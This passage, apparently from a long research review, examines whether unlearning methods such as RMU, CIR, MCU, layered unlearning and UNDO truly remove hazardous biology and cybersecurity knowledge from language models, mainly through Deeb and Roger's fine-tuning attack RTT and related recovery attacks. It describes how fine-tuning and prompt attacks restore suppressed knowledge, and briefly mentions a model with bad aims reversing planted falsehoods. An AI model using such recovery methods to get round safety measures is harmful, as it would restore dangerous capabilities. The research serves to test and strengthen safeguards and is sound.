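Feng and colleagues conclude that such attacks may overstate what a model knows, because the model does better at choosing letters than at writing answers. This is a fair point about misuse, since a person planning an attack needs explanations rather than letters. Łucki and colleagues similarly found that prefixes that got the RMU model producing normal text again often led to confident, wrong answers. But if the question is whether the weights still contain the facts, a model that picks the right letter far more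 often than chance must be getting that information from somewhere. The low score on written answers doesn't cancel that result, and it shows that a tester who tried only written answers would have missed the knowledge.

They therefore recommend that testers state how much information an attack could put into the model, keep that amount small, and report results in several formats.

### How far RTT escapes the objection

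Feng and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger twice, once for their version of WMDP and once in a list of attacks on unlearned models. They never run RTT or discuss the use of independent facts. Their experiments concern attacks like those Łucki and colleagues used. They also misreport one of the results, attributing an RMU score of 62.4% to five samples from the retain set when the samples came from the forget set. The retain-set result was close, at 61.6% after ten samples, so the error has little effect on their argument.

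RTT answers the objection about facts fairly well, because the facts in T are meant not to help with those in V. If the gains in the fictitious-authors experiment came from having several questions about the same person, separating facts as RTT does is the right remedy.

But it is less clear that RTT avoids the problem if the gains came from test-taking habits. T and V are both multiple-choice questions from the same set. If right answers tend to be longer or more carefully worded than wrong ones, a model could learn this from T and apply it to V without knowing the facts. Splitting MMLU by subject doesn't rule this out, since such a habit could work in any subject.

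Deeb and Roger could check this only for Random Birthdays, by running RTT on a model that never knew the facts. That model reached 31.2%. But the problem is least likely in this set, because the names and years are random and a model can pick up little except the format. A similar control for hazardous biology would need a model that had never read about the subject, and one for the Years set would need events from after the model's training.

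Even so, answering habits are unlikely to explain most of the result. RTT brought accuracy on three quite different sets back to near its original level. If RTT were re-teaching the model, a few hundred questions would have to teach it about as much as it had originally learned from its training data. Guessing habits might add some points, which would make the 88% recovery rate somewhat too high. For RMU, there is also evidence from removing directions, which involves no practice on questions.

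### Fixed budgets and leaking prompts

Later tests address only parts of this debate. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) extended WMDP with harmless questions close to the hazardous topics and with several prompt-based attacks. In one attack, a second language model wrote text to put before each question. This text sometimes stated the answer or hinted at it, a clear case of the leakage that Feng and colleagues warn of. Diamant and colleagues could filter out the direct statements but not the hints, so they dropped the attack.

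They used no fine-tuning, and RMU was the most robust method in most of their comparisons. On the published Zephyr-7B model, their best attack reached only 36.4% in biology. Łucki and colleagues got 53.9% from the same model with a prefix attack of the same design, and 61.6% by fine-tuning it on ten samples. A low score under prompting is therefore weak evidence of what is in the weights, even when the attacks are good. On Llama 3 8B, the best attack reached only 28.1%, but the RMU version of that model also scored just 26% on the harmless biology questions, compared with 100% for the original. Its score on high-school and college biology questions fell from 74.7% to 37.9%, so the low score under attack may partly reflect wider damage to its knowledge of biology.

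In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) mainly measure how unlearning changes the weights' sensitivity to hazardous text, to harmless text from the same field and to general text. They also tested relearning in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned WMDP's topics, giving each version the same small amount of fine-tuning on documents from the forget set. The version unlearned with RMU regained about 27 percentage points and the one unlearned with a variant of RMU about 30, while several others regained almost nothing.

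Those low scores did not show that the knowledge was gone, because some of the methods had barely changed the model, leaving no lost accuracy to regain, and others had severely damaged it. Testers who measure only recovery could mistake either kind of method for a success, so it is worth also checking general ability, as Deeb and Roger did.

Ataee and Triantafillou tried only one attack strength. They argue that a relearning test should use few resources, so that it measures how easily the knowledge returns, and that fixing those resources makes methods comparable. They cite Lynch and colleagues and Deeb and Roger for their choice of learning rate, although the range they give is higher than every rate in Deeb and Roger's main experiments.

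Deeb and Roger have a different aim. They urge a wide search over fine-tuning settings because a method can resist some and fail under others, as RepNoise did. Ataee and Triantafillou accept that a stronger attack would recover more from every model and claim only that their ranking holds at the fixed budget. But a ranking at one setting may favour methods that happen to resist that setting, and it can't show that any of them removed the knowledge. Fine-tuning on the forget set might also re-teach the model, though the small budget limits this.

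### Removal in a network small enough to read

In all these tests, researchers infer what is in the weights from how a model behaves. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to inspect directly. Each has two layers and learns to recognise a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each bracketed clause represents a piece of knowledge, and the researchers can see in the first layer's weights how the network encodes it.

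They used three methods to make the networks fail to recognise one clause while still recognising the others. Gradient ascent reverses training on the unwanted clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on that clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network's weights. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on the other clauses only.

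After gradient ascent and the task-vector method, the weights that encoded the clause were almost unchanged, even though the network no longer recognised it. The student's weights did not resemble the original's in this way. That alone doesn't prove that the clause was absent, since a separate network might encode it differently, but the student had not trained on it. The researchers then fine-tuned each network and counted the passes through the data before it again recognised the clause 80% of the time. The table gives the median for the runs that reached 80% within 60 passes.

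| Method | Fine-tuned on the lost clause | Fine-tuned on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 passes (all runs) | 37 passes (46% of runs) |
| Task vector | 10 passes (all runs) | 14 passes (83% of runs) |
| Distillation | 17 passes (all runs) | Never |

This is good support for the reasoning behind RTT. Every network recovered the lost clause when the researchers trained on it directly, and the speed differed only by a factor of about two. Training on the other clauses restored it only in networks that still held the old encoding. Kodama and colleagues also found that fine-tuning moved the weights almost straight back along the path that unlearning had taken.

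The distilled network is also relevant to the LessWrong objection that unlearning might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole that fine-tuning could easily fill. The commenter suggested that robust unlearning might need to fill the hole with invented material first. Roger pointed out that if a developer replaced every fact with its opposite, for instance, an attacker or a model with bad aims could notice the pattern and reverse the answers.

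The small networks did not easily learn the missing clause. Even when the researchers fine-tuned the distilled network on all the clauses together, including the missing one, it never reached 80% within 60 passes. But no two clauses in these formulas shared a variable, so the others gave no clue to the missing one. The formulas are therefore more like a list of independent facts than a connected subject like Harry Potter. The result supports RTT but doesn't answer the objection for connected subjects. Kodama and colleagues leave open whether any of their findings carry over to large models.

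## How developers of unlearning methods have answered

One LessWrong commenter who had worked on WMDP welcomed Deeb and Roger's result and thought people had been too confident in existing unlearning methods. RMU's developers do not appear to have published a formal reply. Most of the answers have been new methods from other researchers, who tested several of them with RTT, Deeb and Roger's attack, which retrains a model on some facts to recover others.

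### Making a model hard to fine-tune

RTT relies on fine-tuning, so a model whose knowledge couldn't be restored that way would pass it. RepNoise aims for this resistance by adding noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text. Deeb and Roger obtained a protected model from RepNoise's developers and split its dataset into parts with little overlap. With the right learning rate and training length, RTT raised the model's accuracy to the level reached by fine-tuning the unprotected original.

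Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks fail. Deeb and Roger did not run RTT on it, but they note that its developers had found it vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights instead of the whole model. LoRA is the best-known method of this kind, and a commenter on Roger's post thought the weakness was devastating because nearly everyone who fine-tunes open-weight models uses LoRA. Roger was less harsh because TAR's developers could add LoRA to the attacks they simulate, but he did not find it reassuring that protection against one kind of fine-tuning did not extend to another.

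Roger expects attackers to keep this advantage. He thinks fine-tuning works with even a little effort and is much harder to patch than jailbreaks, which take attackers a lot of work and which developers can patch individually.

RTT's value depends on Roger being right, as his example of the password-protected model shows. Roger also worries about a developer who uses the same method without a password. Nobody could extract the facts from that model either, but Roger would still suspect that they were there. As tamper resistance improves, a low RTT score becomes weaker evidence of removal, which makes the good scores of some newer methods hard to interpret.

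### Avoiding what facts have in common

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that ordinary unlearning changes the wrong things. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the fact, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or the tendency to give an answer after "is". They found that unlearning this sentence affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, judging by how similar the two weight updates were. On this account, RTT works because unlearning damages general mechanisms that all the facts rely on. Training on T repairs these mechanisms, so the model can recall the facts in V again.

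CIR tries to leave the shared machinery alone. It changes only the model's MLP modules, the parts of each layer where researchers think models store most of their factual knowledge. In ordinary training, the update to a module's weights is the product of two vectors: the activation entering the module, and the gradient, which indicates how the module's output should change to lower the loss. CIR filters both vectors before multiplying them. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors vary most across the forget set, on the assumption that whatever is common to many texts is not specific to any one fact. For an activation **a** (with the average direction already taken out) and principal components **p**₁ to **p**ₖ, the filtered version is

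$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{pure}} = \mathbf{a} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{p}_i)\,\mathbf{p}_i$$

Sondej and Yang filtered 24 components out of the activations and 36 out of the gradients. They paired this filter with a new objective, MLP breaking, which trains the MLP modules to produce outputs on hazardous text that don't overlap with their original ones. With an objective that only lowered the probability of the right answer, the model could no longer recall the answer but could still recognise it in a multiple-choice question.

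They tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with selected WMDP questions and an attack modelled on RTT. They report that CIR reduced accuracy after the attack over 30 times as much as Circuit Breakers, the best older method they tried, while doing a thirtieth of the damage to general performance. The first ratio is large mostly because so little of Circuit Breakers' effect survived the attack. The original model scores about 64% on these biology questions and guessing gives 25%, so no method can reduce accuracy by much more than 40 points. Circuit Breakers' reduction was therefore at most little more than one point.

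Sondej and Yang also offer an explanation of Deeb and Roger's result. Across 50 unlearning runs, drops in accuracy that occurred before the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1% persisted after fine-tuning, while later drops were usually reversed. Deeb and Roger had allowed 5% damage, so by this account they should have expected all the lost accuracy to return. But their 5% was a fall in accuracy rather than a rise in loss, so the two figures aren't comparable. Sondej and Yang also found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, choosing the highest value for which the pattern held. And when they stopped the older methods at 0.1%, none had lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so those methods had done hardly any early unlearning that could survive fine-tuning.

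### Directions that retraining restores slowly

Xiao and colleagues measured which changes come back. They took the principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the forget set and tracked the model's movement along each one, first during unlearning and then during RTT. A few dominant components account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning moved the model mostly along these, and RTT often reversed more than 90% of that movement. The minor components moved less and recovered less. Using a simplified linear model of training, they derive the share of the change that retraining undoes along component *k*:

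$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, T_r is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If one component has a hundred times the variance of another, retraining restores it about a hundred times as fast. Intuitively, dominant components carry features that many texts share, so every example in T pushes the model back in the same direction, whereas minor components carry details of individual texts, so the pushes from different examples cancel out.

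Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training can make progress mainly by changing the minor ones. MCU can be added to RMU or MLP breaking, and it works alongside CIR, which filters the weight updates instead of the loss. The table gives percentage accuracy after unlearning and then after RTT. The original model scored 68.4% on Years (questions about the dates of events) and 57.6% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions.

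| Method | Years | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0 → 64.3 | 28.7 → 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 30.8 → 54.9 | 28.8 → 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 30.7 → 37.4 | 28.0 → 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 33.7 | 31.7 → 43.3 |
| MLP breaking | 27.0 → 51.5 | 27.3 → 55.8 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 32.7 → 39.4 | 20.2 → 37.2 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 30.9 | 25.9 → 31.6 |

These results are far better than Deeb and Roger got from any method on facts learned in pretraining. On Years, CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU without CIR has fairly little effect on either set. Combining RMU with both CIR and MCU also lowered the MMLU score from 65.1% to 57.2% on Years, a large drop, but combining MLP breaking with both lowered it by only about one point.

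In the cybersecurity test, MLP breaking with CIR and sharpness-aware minimisation did slightly better than any version of MCU, at 28.5% after RTT. Sharpness-aware minimisation is an older technique for finding weights that can be changed slightly with little effect on behaviour. The combination did worse than MCU on the other two sets. Differences this small mean little because V uses only a fifth of each filtered WMDP set, or about 41 of the 203 cybersecurity questions and 29 of the 144 biology questions.

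The Years results also count against the 0.1% rule. RMU with CIR raised the model's loss on Wikipedia text by about 10%, a hundred times Sondej and Yang's threshold, but RTT still recovered only seven points. Where the changes fall seems to matter more than how much general damage they do, which fits Xiao and colleagues' account better. Their control experiment on the cybersecurity questions also fits that account. When they removed middle-ranked or random components instead of the dominant ones, accuracy after RTT was about 37%, no better than without MCU.

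### Removal, or resistance to RTT?

The theory behind MCU describes changes that retraining undoes slowly, which is closer to tamper resistance than to removal. Xiao and colleagues go further and argue that even unlimited training on the related facts in T would not restore the minor components, because T carries no information about the details peculiar to V. But this would also be true if each fact were still in the model but hidden in a different way, and Deeb and Roger warned that RTT could miss this kind of hiding. CIR and MCU both steer unlearning towards what is specific to each fact, so a low RTT score is least conclusive for these methods.

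Xiao and colleagues tried one attack designed with their method in mind. The attacker has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one so that its activations on T match the original's. A real attacker with the original model would have no need to do this, but it makes sense as a test. In cybersecurity, gradient ascent went from 25.2% back to 58.6%. MLP breaking with CIR rose from 19.1% to 35.8%, but with MCU added it rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%. In biology, the version with MCU rose from 23.9% to 28.0%.

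They call this attacker strictly stronger than RTT. It has more information, but in cybersecurity it recovered slightly less from both CIR versions than RTT did. It also has the same blind spot as RTT, because it still uses T to reach V. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, or whether quantisation (compressing the model by rounding its weights) restores the knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that CIR and MCU removed part of the knowledge. When Deeb and Roger built a model that hid birthdays person by person, RTT still brought accuracy back to 83%, so it can detect at least some selective hiding. Repeating that experiment with CIR or MCU, in a model whose facts are stored in frozen layers, would show whether RTT can also recover knowledge hidden by these methods. Until someone does this, the CIR and MCU results are good evidence that the methods resist fine-tuning, but weaker evidence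 that they remove knowledge.

CIR's developers have since extended the approach. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested *RepSelect*, which also filters out principal components, on four model families. They report that it cut accuracy after relearning by 4 to 50 times as much as the strongest of five older methods, and that it almost completely withstood prompts containing a few worked examples. They also used it to unlearn abusive tendencies, which are less like a list of facts.

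### Hiding facts in layers

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, start from a different explanation of RTT's success. They suggest that ordinary unlearning creates one mechanism, an inhibitor, that suppresses all the forgotten facts together. Fine-tuning on any of the facts switches it off for the rest. Their answer is to create several inhibitors by dividing the facts into groups, here A, B and C:

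1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while training it to keep C.
3. Unlearn all three.

The first step forces the model to suppress A without suppressing the other groups. If an attacker later retrains on B or C, the inhibitors that cover those groups should switch off, but the one that covers only A should stay on. Retraining on A first avoids this obstacle because it switches off every inhibitor that covers A at once. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP after fine-tuning on one group and testing on another.

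| Fine-tuned on → tested on | RMU, trained on questions | Layered RMU, trained on questions | Layered RMU, trained on raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43 | 26 | 36 |
| B → A | 41 | 31 | 44 |
| A → C | 45 | 50 | 54 |

The barrier works in only one direction, as the explanation predicts, and it is much weaker when the attacker trains on raw text instead of multiple-choice questions. Going from B to A, the same model scored 31% after training on questions and 44% after training on text, so a tester who used only questions would have greatly overestimated how much of A was gone. Some of the difference could be re-teaching, because Qian and colleagues split the questions at random and many WMDP questions overlap. Still, this is the clearest practical example of RTT in its usual format underestimating what a model still knows.

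The layered method's developers explain that it hides facts behind more obstacles. It also needs careful tuning at every stage, and the number of pairs of groups the model must tell apart grows roughly with the square of the number of groups. The method may be most useful as evidence about how ordinary unlearning works.

### Copying the behaviour into damaged weights

A more drastic option is to abandon the old weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested the best behaviour that unlearning could achieve. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models behaved almost identically.

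When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle did. Matching the oracle's outputs constrains the model's behavior on the text it sees, but many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. Training that starts from weights containing Korean can therefore settle on a nearby set that suppresses Korean without removing it. Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random initial weights on the oracle's outputs, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle because it had no earlier knowledge to recover. They found the same pattern when the skills to be forgotten were multiplication and division.

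In practice nobody has an oracle, so they distilled an ordinary unlearned model instead. A student with random initial weights again resisted relearning far better than its teacher. But this costs nearly as much as training from scratch. Their cheaper method, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ is the weights, *N* is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model is lost. The student is an exact copy at α = 0 and keeps nothing of the old weights at α = 1. Distillation then repairs the student using the teacher's outputs. In the small models, more damage slowed relearning and lengthened the repair. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the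 pretraining data.

These tests fine-tune on the forbidden material itself, so relearning alone does not prove that the model had kept the knowledge. The comparison with the oracle solves this by showing how fast a model that starts with no Korean learns it. The results also agree with those from Kodama and colleagues' tiny networks, where only distillation kept the lost clause from returning when the networks were trained on other clauses.

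There is less evidence on hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on WMDP using Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, with α = 0.25 and no noise. The model relearned more slowly under seven kinds of attack but lost nearly 5% on MMLU, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers blame too little repair training, since they distilled on text equal in size to 0.015% of the original corpus.

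Without noise, the damage only shrinks every weight by a quarter. Anyone could reverse that by multiplying the weights by 4/3, so this step removes no information by Deeb and Roger's definition. Any removal must happen during the small amount of distillation that follows. The evidence that UNDO removes knowledge therefore comes mainly from the small models with much heavier damage.

### Keeping the knowledge out

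Roger saw two further possibilities. One is to teach the model false versions of the hazardous facts, mixed with the true ones so well that it can't tell which are true. Deeb and Roger tried a simple version of this by training on random incorrect answers, and it failed on knowledge learned in pretraining. A better version would need convincing documents. Roger also warns that ordinary users might receive the false information, and that attackers could catalogue the falsehoods or check many answers against an outside source. Lying to a model could also make it harder for a company to make credible promises to its AI systems later.

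Developers could instead filter hazardous documents out of the pretraining data. Strictly, this isn't unlearning, because the model never acquires the knowledge. Roger worried that a capable model might still infer what the filter removed, and that a stricter filter might damage the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. A developer would also have to get the filter right on the first large training run, since experiments on smaller models are an imperfect guide to larger ones.

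For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and its collaborators trained models on data from which they had filtered out text about dual-use biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text. The blocklist filter removed about 10% of the training data, much of it harmless, but this did little harm to performance on most benchmarks. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that filtering too little is a more common danger than filtering too much.

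Such models could also supply the control that RTT has lacked for hazardous biology, a model that never read about the subject.

Filtering can't help with models that already exist, and it depends on finding the hazardous documents among a vast number of others. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have worked on a compromise. The model learns the knowledge, but training confines it to a known part of the network that developers can later delete. One way to do this, gradient routing, blocks chosen documents from updating the rest of the weights. Deleting that part should then remove the knowledge rather than hide it, if none of it leaked into the other weights during training.

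Even perfect unlearning removes knowledge only from a model's weights. The model can still use hazardous information from a web search or from a document in its prompt.
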